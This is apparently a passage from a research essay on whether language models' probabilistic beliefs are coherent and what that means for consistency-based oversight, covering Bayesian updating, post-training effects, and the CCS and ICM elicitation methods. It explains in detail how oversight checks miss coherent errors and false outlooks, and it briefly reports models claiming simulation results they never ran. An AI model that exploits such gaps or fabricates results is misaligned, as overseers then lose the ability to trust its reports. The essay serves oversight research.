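Coherence also constrains how beliefs change. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares how far evidence shifts a model's odds with how far it should. For example, it measures how the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." changes the model's odds that a writer's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log odds should equal the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the model gives to that sentence after each author's name.

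Over 6,460 cases, the correlation between actual and expected changes rose from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Across all the models, this score correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. Fluri and colleagues had found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues tentatively attribute the discrepancy to a different way of scoring.

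Updates can correlate highly with the correct ones and still be too small. In every model, they averaged less than half the correct size. If an update is half the correct size on the log scale, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 multiplies them only by four. Imran and colleagues could not explain this shortfall. Part of it could come from the test, because naming an author and then describing a preference produces a different text from doing so in the reverse order, and a coherent predictor of text need not give both texts the same probability. The study covers only models without post-training, none larger than 15 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current assistants.

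Filbry and colleagues tested newer and post-trained models on two tasks. In the first, a game of twenty questions about animals, they compared each model's beliefs with Bayesian updates on its own answers about which animals fit. In the second, ProteinWorld, the model has to identify a fictional protein from experimental results. The prompt gives all the probabilities needed, so there is one correct posterior.

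Five open models that answered without reasoning ended up giving the true answer over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, three newer models came close to the correct posterior on the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. On a harder version that requires simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools fell well short of the correct posterior, and models reported results of simulations they had never run. Gemini matched the ideal agent once it could run Python code. Current models can therefore often carry out Bayesian updates when they can reason or run code, even if a single forward pass doesn't produce them.

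### What post-training does to a belief state

Pretraining rewards a network for accurate prediction, and post-training then rewards it for good answers. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how this change affects a network's belief state. They trained small networks on sources whose hidden state had two parts, then rewarded answers that depended on only one part. The further training could erase the network's beliefs about the other part. It could also reroute the answers, which then no longer depended on those beliefs even though the activations still contained them. Or it could rescale the beliefs, so that they took up less of the variation in the activations but still affected the answers.

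The outcome depended largely on whether training included an anchor, which is a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. With an anchor, the best policy gives an answer a the probability

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(q(a)/β),

where π₀(a) is the original probability, q(a) is the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same expected reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. If the original model gave two equally good answers 30% and 10%, training can make both more probable, but the odds stay at three to one. Without the anchor, any split between them earns the same reward.

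The small networks behaved as this predicts. With an anchor of ordinary strength, they kept the original odds. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the beliefs relevant to the next symbol were still 98% as easy to decode, but their effect on the answers fell to 15% of its earlier level. The only beliefs almost completely erased were those that were not needed for the reward or next-symbol prediction, and this took 50,000 training steps with a setting that steadily shrinks the network's parameters.

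Larger models gave similar results. Li, Zheng and colleagues repeated Balcells and colleagues' decoding test on three Qwen models before and after post-training, and the best R² for the belief states changed by at most 0.05. They also trained two Qwen models with reinforcement learning on artificial letter sequences. Without an anchor, the log odds between equally rewarded letters grew by a factor of ten to twenty. A tenfold increase turns a 60–40 split into 98–2. With an anchor, the odds returned to their original values.

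According to Li, Zheng and colleagues, most current recipes for reinforcement learning omit the anchor. An assistant trained this way could have moderate probabilities in its activations but give nearly certain answers. However, the largest model in these experiments had only four billion parameters, and nobody has measured how large the effect is in post-training on natural tasks.

### Why answers from separate conversations conflict

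There are three possible explanations for the Dutch books. The models might be coherent mixtures whose weights shift with each prompt, as in the earlier example of the two speakers. They might make random errors or calculate badly. Or they might form a separate estimate in each conversation, with no common set of beliefs behind the answers.

Random error is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced incoherence only slightly. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured random error separately for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They asked it for the probability that a label applied to a passage and, in another request, the probability that it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed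 from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what the variation between repeated requests could explain.

Faulty calculation is harder to rule out, since a model can make the same mistake every time. It clearly affects the updating tasks, where reasoning and code removed most of the error. But the conflicts between separate conversations can't be due only to the model without reasoning, because they were common for nearly every combination of model and rule. The arithmetic is also simple, since a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 only has to subtract it from one. In a new conversation, the model doesn't have that earlier answer.

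The improvement within one dialogue doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations. Filbry and colleagues attribute the conflicts to the lack of a persistent common representation. But an ideal mixture also carries nothing over between conversations, since it starts each one with the same prior and updates only on that conversation's text. Its answers would also become more consistent within one dialogue, where all the questions share a context. The important question is whether separate answers draw on the same beliefs about the facts before the prompt shifts the mixture weights.

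Some of Andrews and Sarkar's notes fit the reweighting account well. One of the notes that raised incoherence most was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". This is weak evidence that a stock will rise when it is attached to a question about a rise, and weak evidence against a rise when it is attached to the opposite question. A coherent forecaster that gave the remark any weight would therefore answer the two questions inconsistently. The same could apply to a note expressing optimism about "this". But it is hard to see what a note about the battery level could reveal about a stock, or why its meaning should change when the question contains "not".

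Li, He and Li's comparison also counts against reweighting as a complete explanation. They tested Qwen3.8-27B on the same passages and questions. When they took probabilities from the model's first word, "yes" or "no", those for a statement and its negation added up to only 0.74 on average, and the model favoured "no" for both in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, they added up to 1.05. The passage and definitions were the same in both versions, so much of the conflict seems to come from how the model turns its internal state into an answer.

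The reweighting explanation also needs a stricter test than it has had. If any wording can shift the weights by any amount, the explanation fits every possible set of answers. To support it, researchers would have to measure the shift independently, for example by tracking which speaker the activations resemble, and then predict whether the sum will be too high or too low.

Balcells and colleagues' experiments showed that language models can form belief states within a single context, so the strongest claim, that they have no belief state at all, is wrong there. The states formed slowly, however, since predictions levelled off only after 5,000 to 10,000 letters, far more than a typical question contains. The experiments don't show that two short prompts about the same fact lead to the same belief.

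*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency in a game where a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model can contradict an earlier answer, or its internal choice can drift to another object that still fits all its answers. Drift shows that the model has no fixed choice, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a belief state. A predictor could assign probabilities to many objects and rule some out as the game goes on, without ever settling on one.

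Incoherent probabilities don't prove that a model lacks usable beliefs either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that someone can act on the beliefs they report even if those beliefs break the laws of probability. A model can also have consistent beliefs behind inconsistent answers, as the taxi network did.

Paleka and colleagues, Andrews and Sarkar, and Filbry and colleagues examined only the models' answers. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask a question and its negation in separate conversations and decode the model's belief about the fact in each. If the beliefs match while the answers conflict, the conflict arises from the choice of speaker or the step from belief to answer. If the beliefs differ, and nothing in either prompt is evidence about the fact, the model is not behaving like a single coherent mixture.

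## Which kind of coherence consistency-based oversight needs

An overseer can use consistency to expose errors or to select answers. To expose errors, the overseer asks an AI system related questions and looks for inconsistencies in its answers. To select answers when nobody knows the right ones, the overseer searches for the set of answers that fits together best and treats it as correct. Selecting answers requires a stronger assumption, because the overseer must treat consistency as evidence of truth as well as treating inconsistency as evidence of error.

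These uses rely on four conditions, and a Bayesian mixture guarantees very little of what they require.

| Condition | Which use needs it | What a mixture guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are about the same facts in every context | Both | Nothing, since a prompt can change who seems to be speaking |
| Irrelevant wording doesn't change beliefs | Both | Wording that is no evidence about the facts leaves beliefs about them alone, but can still change the answers |
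| Errors don't fit together | Both | Nothing, since one mistaken speaker's errors can fit together perfectly |
| The true answers are the most coherent set | Selecting answers | Nothing, since a false outlook can be just as predictable |

### Exposing errors

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. This is true however the model works, so it applies to mixtures too. Fluri and colleagues mostly tested models against rules that have no exceptions, accepting that they would find fewer errors so that the ones they did find would be real.

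The method exposes serious errors even in very strong systems. In one position from a master-level chess game, Leela Chess Zero gave Black a 68% chance of winning. The move it recommended was a blunder, and after Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Errors this large are rare, but a targeted search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Increasing Leela's own search eightfold reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven.

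Inconsistency proves that something is wrong with the answers, but overseers often want to draw conclusions about the system that produced them. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests could help detect lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. For a mixture, treating inconsistency as a sign of lying can produce false alarms. The detective with three equally probable worlds contradicted himself while honestly reporting coherent beliefs. The text predictor that was certain bats can see failed the negation check because the two questions suggested different speakers. In both cases the overseer would be right that the answers can't all be trusted, but wrong to conclude that the system is lying or has no settled view of the facts.

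An overseer who responds by demanding consistent answers can also increase the expected number of errors, because any consistent set of answers would have more expected errors than the detective's contradictory ones.

Missed errors may be a bigger problem in practice than false alarms. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and reports. They changed each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, and scored how well the answers agreed from 0 to 1.

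| Agreement | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

The odds of an error were about eight times as high for inconsistent answers as for consistent ones, but consistent answers were so much more common that they still included 60% of all the errors. Throwing out every inconsistent answer would lower the error rate only from 8.7% to 5.8%. A stricter threshold would not help much either, because in 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

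Asking a second model catches some of these errors. The two models were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common, about three and a half times as many as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were independent. Some of this overlap must come from questions that are hard for any model, so it needn't mean that the two share misconceptions. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a more hopeful result on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where disagreement between models of the same size from different families was as good at revealing errors as checking by a much stronger model. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options, a stronger checker worked better, presumably because it had learned facts that the other model hadn't.

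A mixture can reason correctly and still make consistent errors if the context makes it nearly certain that the speaker is a mistaken one. Consistency checks work best on errors that arise separately for each question, such as slips in calculation, and worst on errors with a common source.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

The best-known attempt to select answers by consistency looks inside the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). For each yes-or-no question, they write one text that ends with "Yes" and another that ends with "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average activations of each group, so that the two groups no longer differ simply because of the last word. They then train a linear probe, a simple function of the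 activations, to give each text a probability of being true. Its loss on a question is

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²,

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities for the two texts. The first term requires them to add up to one. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could score perfectly by always returning 0.5. No term involves the correct answer.

Burns and colleagues defend the method by arguing that truth has a structure that few other features of a model are likely to share. For example, a probe that detects whether a text is about animals gives the same result for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so its two probabilities can't add up to one unless both are 0.5. A probe that detects truth gives opposite results for the two texts. Burns has also argued that a capable model will probably represent only a few features that behave like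 truth, such as what is true and what a human would say. If researchers could list them all, they would need very little more information to pick the right one. Questions too hard for any human might provide it, since the feature for what a human would say should give uncertain answers there, while the feature for the model's own view gives confident ones.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. The speaker account would predict this difference, since wrong answers in the prompt are evidence about who is writing but not about the facts. The misleading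 prompts had little effect on the other models, however, so the result depends largely on UnifiedQA.

The loss fits poorly with a mixture, though. A mixture that gives a claim a probability of 2/3 and its negation 1/3 has a loss of 1/9, although these probabilities are coherent. A probe that gives a false claim a probability of 1 and its negation 0 has a loss of zero. CCS also compares each claim only with its own negation, so the detective's contradictory answers (yes to a key, yes to an accomplice, no to both together) would have no loss. Because reversing every verdict leaves the loss unchanged, the method can't identify which of its two groups contains the true claims. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate, though they also describe how conjunctions could identify the true group without labels.

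*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) presents the strongest objection to the argument from structure, a short proof that any way of sorting questions into two groups can achieve a perfect CCS loss. For example, a probe could return 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one, and the probe is always confident. The animal detector fails only because it ignores the last word, and a probe that combines the topic with the last word would pass.

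This proves that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS often learned to tell which word was there, and its accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS and two other unsupervised methods learned Alice's opinion instead. When the prompt gave Alice's general position but not her verdict on each text, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, still learned her opinion on the texts that her position concerned.

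Alice is a speaker hypothesis. Her opinion reverses when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", just as the truth does, so no test based on negation can exclude it. A mixture over many speakers could supply one such feature for each speaker. Burns's suggestion about very hard questions would separate the truth from the view of a cautious expert, who admits to not knowing, but not from the view of someone who is confidently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to remain for more sophisticated methods, which may still find a simulated character's knowledge instead of the model's own.

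### The case for coherence as a guide to truth

Later methods have a better record than CCS. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels and then uses them to train or prompt the model. It scores a set of labels as

score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

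where P is the probability that a model without post-training gives to a label after seeing all the other questions with their labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well each label can be guessed from the rest. The contradictions come from very simple rules, such as that two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right. The rules are there because giving every question the same label would otherwise score well. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or changes one label at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the score.

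Llama 3 models trained on labels from ICM did as well as those trained on correct labels at recognising common misconceptions and checking solutions to school maths problems. They did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. The results were so close to those from correct labels that Wen and colleagues suspected the correct labels had leaked. They removed these labels from the files and repeated the experiments. One of the researchers also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

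In another experiment, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human judges reached 60%. The human labels were perfectly consistent, so consistency alone can't explain ICM's success. The model must also have contained information that the search could bring out.

Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM instead of human judgements to produce the reward signal. On average, it scored about as well as a version trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another reward model assigned the scores, so they measure agreement with an existing standard more than truthfulness. Still, this test was much more realistic than those earlier methods had passed.

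*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This differs from probabilistic coherence, which is a property of stated probabilities. Because more probable sets of answers can be given shorter codes, the most coherent set is also the one with the shortest code. On this account, debate between two copies of a model is one way to maximise coherence, and ICM is a close relative that predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

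Their main theorem concerns a learner with N labelled questions and any number of unlabelled ones. The learner chooses the complete set of answers that does best on the labelled questions, after a penalty for the length of its code under some prior. With probability 1 − δ, the learner's accuracy is at least

average accuracy of answer sets from the data source − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N),

plus a smaller correction that is more favourable the closer the prior is to the source of the data. A pretrained language model is probably the closest approximation to that source that anyone has. So among all priors that people could actually use, a pretrained model gives the highest guaranteed accuracy. This is a good reason to expect coherence under a pretrained model to be a better guide than, say, the length of a computer program that produces the answers.

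Experiments by Qiu and colleagues also support this. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult maths problems, along with deceptive ones that were wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too weak to follow the mathematics, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each one alone. When the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. The errors apparently didn't support one another, which is what consistency-based oversight needs. However, the instructions had asked for convincing errors, not mutually supporting ones. In another experiment, repeatedly revising answers to make them more predictable from one another raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school maths from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy on questions outside the revised set rose from about 30% to 40%.

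The theorem's assumptions limit what it establishes for oversight. It needs labelled examples, which the learner draws at random from the questions of interest. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that maximising coherence alone would have a similar effect. The theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the code length of a typical set of answers. If the code takes 300 bits for 1,000 questions and log₂(1/δ) is 3,000, the penalty is √(6,000/N), which stays above one until there are 6,000 labelled examples. With a few hundred labels, the theorem would guarantee no accuracy. Its value is in comparing priors, though Qiu and colleagues caution that the prior with the best lower bound may not give the best results in practice.

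"Accuracy" in the theorem also means agreement with answers from the data source. If the source is a truthful answer key, accurate answers are true. If the source is everything that people write, the theorem favours sets of answers that people tend to give together, and the preference for true ones has to come from the labelled examples.

An example from Qiu and colleagues shows how choosing the most coherent set of answers differs from averaging. People are asked which sauce they use on burgers and which they use on fries. With probability 0.3, someone answers mayonnaise to both. The remaining 0.7 is split equally among the four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise for both is the most coherent pair, with probability 0.3 against 0.175 for each of the others. But someone who guesses it expects only 0.6 correct answers out of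 two, whereas someone who guesses mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries expects 0.7. Maximising coherence picks the most probable single hypothesis about the whole set, even when most of the probability is spread across other hypotheses.

Pushing coherence too far can also lead to wrong answers. In the school maths experiment, early versions of the procedure sometimes settled on answers that were highly predictable and mostly wrong. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the original model without the revised answers in its context.

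### Several coherent outlooks

A set of labels can be coherent because it is true or because it expresses one consistent outlook. Suppose a model's predictions are a mixture over two kinds of speaker, who disagree on all of 20 yes-or-no questions and each give their own side's answer 90% of the time. If all 20 labels follow one side, any 19 of them make it practically certain which side the speaker is on. Each label then has a probability of about 0.9 given the rest, and the mutual predictability is −3.0 bits. With ten labels from each side and equal prior weights, it is −49.5 bits. The score is therefore much higher when all the labels follow one side, but it is the same whichever side they follow, so it gives no reason to choose one side over the other.

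How common each side is also hardly affects its score. Even a side that starts with a weight of only 1% scores practically the same, because 19 labels are more than enough to identify it. The score depends on how reliably each side repeats its own answers. If speakers on the rarer side give that side's answer 95% of the time, their labels score −1.5 bits and win. Qiu and colleagues' measure does include the prior weight, but only as a single penalty of 6.6 bits. With more than about 85 questions, the rarer but more consistent side wins by that measure too.

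The same arithmetic explains when these methods should find the truth. If people who know the answers agree, while those who don't know them make many different mistakes, true labels are easier to predict from one another than false ones. This is often the case for school maths. This account fits Krestnikov's finding that networks preferred correct answers over scattered errors but not over a single false rule.

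Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to find the outlooks of different groups. Each prompt named a country or a US political affiliation, and ICM chose labels for survey questions without seeing how anyone had answered. They then gave Llama-3.1-70B either these labels or the correct labels from the surveys as examples, and tested how well it predicted the group's most common answers to other questions.

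| Survey questions | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with survey labels |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| US parties and independents | 81.9% | 81.0% |

Democrats and Republicans give opposing answers to many of these questions, yet ICM found a useful set of labels for both. The same procedure recovered whichever outlook the prompt specified, so coherence can't have selected the better one. However, ICM didn't significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or political independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. The model may have seen too little text from some of these groups, and independents may not share an outlook.

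Mahbub and colleagues also altered the ICM labels to fit together less well while remaining just as accurate. Accuracy on the survey questions fell by about eight percentage points, and for countries it was no better than without examples. A mixture would behave this way, because labels that fit together concentrate its weight on one outlook, which then predicts new answers, while scattered errors leave the weight spread over several.

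These results are weaker evidence about facts than about values. No observation could settle whether the government should do more to reduce inequality, so neither outlook has to change to fit the evidence. A false claim about arithmetic or geography, by contrast, tends to conflict with other things people write. The surveys also define the correct label as the group's most common answer, so ICM, given the group's name, was recovering a fact about what its members think. Mahbub and colleagues' experiments show that opposed outlooks can both be highly coherent, but not that false accounts of the physical world are usually as coherent as true ones. Facts constrain the text less when the subject is disputed history or the future, so those cases are more like values.

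Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested factual questions for cases where another feature is more salient than truth, meaning it stands out more in the model's activations or predictions. In one test, the model had to say which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution had a smaller effect, and a change of tense had almost none.

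In another test, the model had to classify political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Whether a statement leaned left or right was unrelated to whether it was true. Every method found political leaning when the prompt asked about it. But when the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method still sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth, and the exceptions combined many probes.

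Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM, but they did test a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It repeatedly labels questions using the model's own earlier labels. Wen and colleagues had found a similar limit for ICM. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at finding it, because nothing about good poetry in general suggests that preference.

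The methods also failed to recognise questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political ideals and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths. That share would have been nearly 100% if the methods had been confident about the maths and undecided about the ideals. It was under 60% for every method without full supervision, so these methods were almost as confident about the ideals as about the maths. Methods that reward confident or mutually predictable labels push towards one side of such claims, whereas a mixture could keep its weight divided.

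### Remedies

Asking for probabilities instead of flat answers removes the contradictions that come from rounding. It also allows a complete test of coherence, as Andrews points out. De Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so if a search for the best Dutch book finds none, the answers are coherent. But the bat predictor still fails the negation check, because asking for probabilities doesn't keep the speaker fixed, and coherent errors still go undetected. Selection methods would also need to change, since CCS penalises moderate probabilities by design.

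When a model answers related questions in one conversation, it has access to its earlier answers. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple version in which GPT-4 had to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of pairs whose probabilities added up to a total more than 0.2 away from one fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of questions that got very different forecasts when reworded rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Improving one kind of consistency therefore didn't produce general consistency, although later experiments with larger groups of questions in one conversation had better results.

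A shared conversation makes errors harder to expose because it makes them consistent with each other. The earlier bat predictor puts weight 0.8 on the informed speaker (right 95% of the time) and 0.2 on the mistaken one (right 10% of the time). It answers a question and its negation by sampling, and neither wording changes the starting weights.

| | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
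| Both answers true | 61% | 72% |
| Both answers false (consistent) | 5% | 16% |
| Answers contradict each other | 34% | 11% |
| Share of consistent pairs that are false | 7% | 18% |

When a model answers two questions in one conversation, it treats a false first answer as evidence that the speaker is mistaken, so its second answer is likely to be false as well. The model therefore passes the consistency check more often, but passing is weaker evidence that the answers are true. This suggests asking the questions in one conversation to get a usable set of answers, and in separate conversations to catch mistakes.

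Fixing a role deals with the change of speaker more directly. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and checking consistency only within that role, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. If the role makes one speaker nearly certain in every prompt, differences in wording will barely change which speaker the model predicts. But a predictor playing a forecaster gives the probabilities a forecaster would give, mistakes included, even if it could do better. A role with false beliefs can therefore pass every consistency check. Assigning a role also doesn't always make a model more consistent. Andrews cites evidence that specialist personas, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made models' choices between goods less consistent with any single set of preferences.

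A system could also carry an explicit belief state from one conversation to the next, such as a stored table of the three worlds in the burglary case and their probabilities. It would answer each question by adding up the probabilities of the worlds where the claim is true, so its answers would be coherent however the questions were worded. A complete table is impractical for large subjects, because 20 unrelated yes-or-no claims already allow more than a million worlds. A practical version would have to leave out many of the connections between claims, which could make the answers inconsistent again. The evidence for this remedy is indirect and comes mainly from the improvement that Filbry and colleagues found when models could see their earlier answers.

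If the system stored its belief state in a table, consistency checks would lose most of their use for finding errors. They would test only whether the system adds correctly, so a table full of false entries would pass. The network might also hold beliefs in its activations that differ from the table and affect its other behaviour. An overseer would still gain one stated set of beliefs to inspect, compare with the network's activations, and score as the facts come in.

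Labelled examples are the only one of these remedies that can favour one coherent set of answers over another. With the two kinds of speaker, each label that matches one side multiplies that side's odds by nine, so three labels raise it from 1% to 88%. However, labels help only on questions where the candidates disagree, and they mostly agree on easy questions. For example, an expert's opinion may differ from the truth only on questions that people can't check.

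Canavan and colleagues' experiments with easy labels had mixed results, as this would suggest. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to harder tasks. On a test of telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B. No unsupervised method exceeded 75% when nearly all the training examples were safe. But with the 8-billion-parameter version, the same kind of probe scored only 67%, and on the fact-checked statements it tracked political leaning, as most of the others did. Combining easy labels with CCS or with groups of probes helped in some tests and not in others. Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this approach either, because easy cases are not a random sample of the questions that matter.

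The choice of labels therefore matters as much as their number. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's predictions improved more when humans labeled the questions it was least certain about than when they labeled the same number of arbitrary questions. For facts beyond human expertise, the most useful labels would come from questions where experts are likely to be wrong and the answer will eventually be known. Forecasting questions can provide some of these labels, because events settle them even when no human could have judged the answer in advance.
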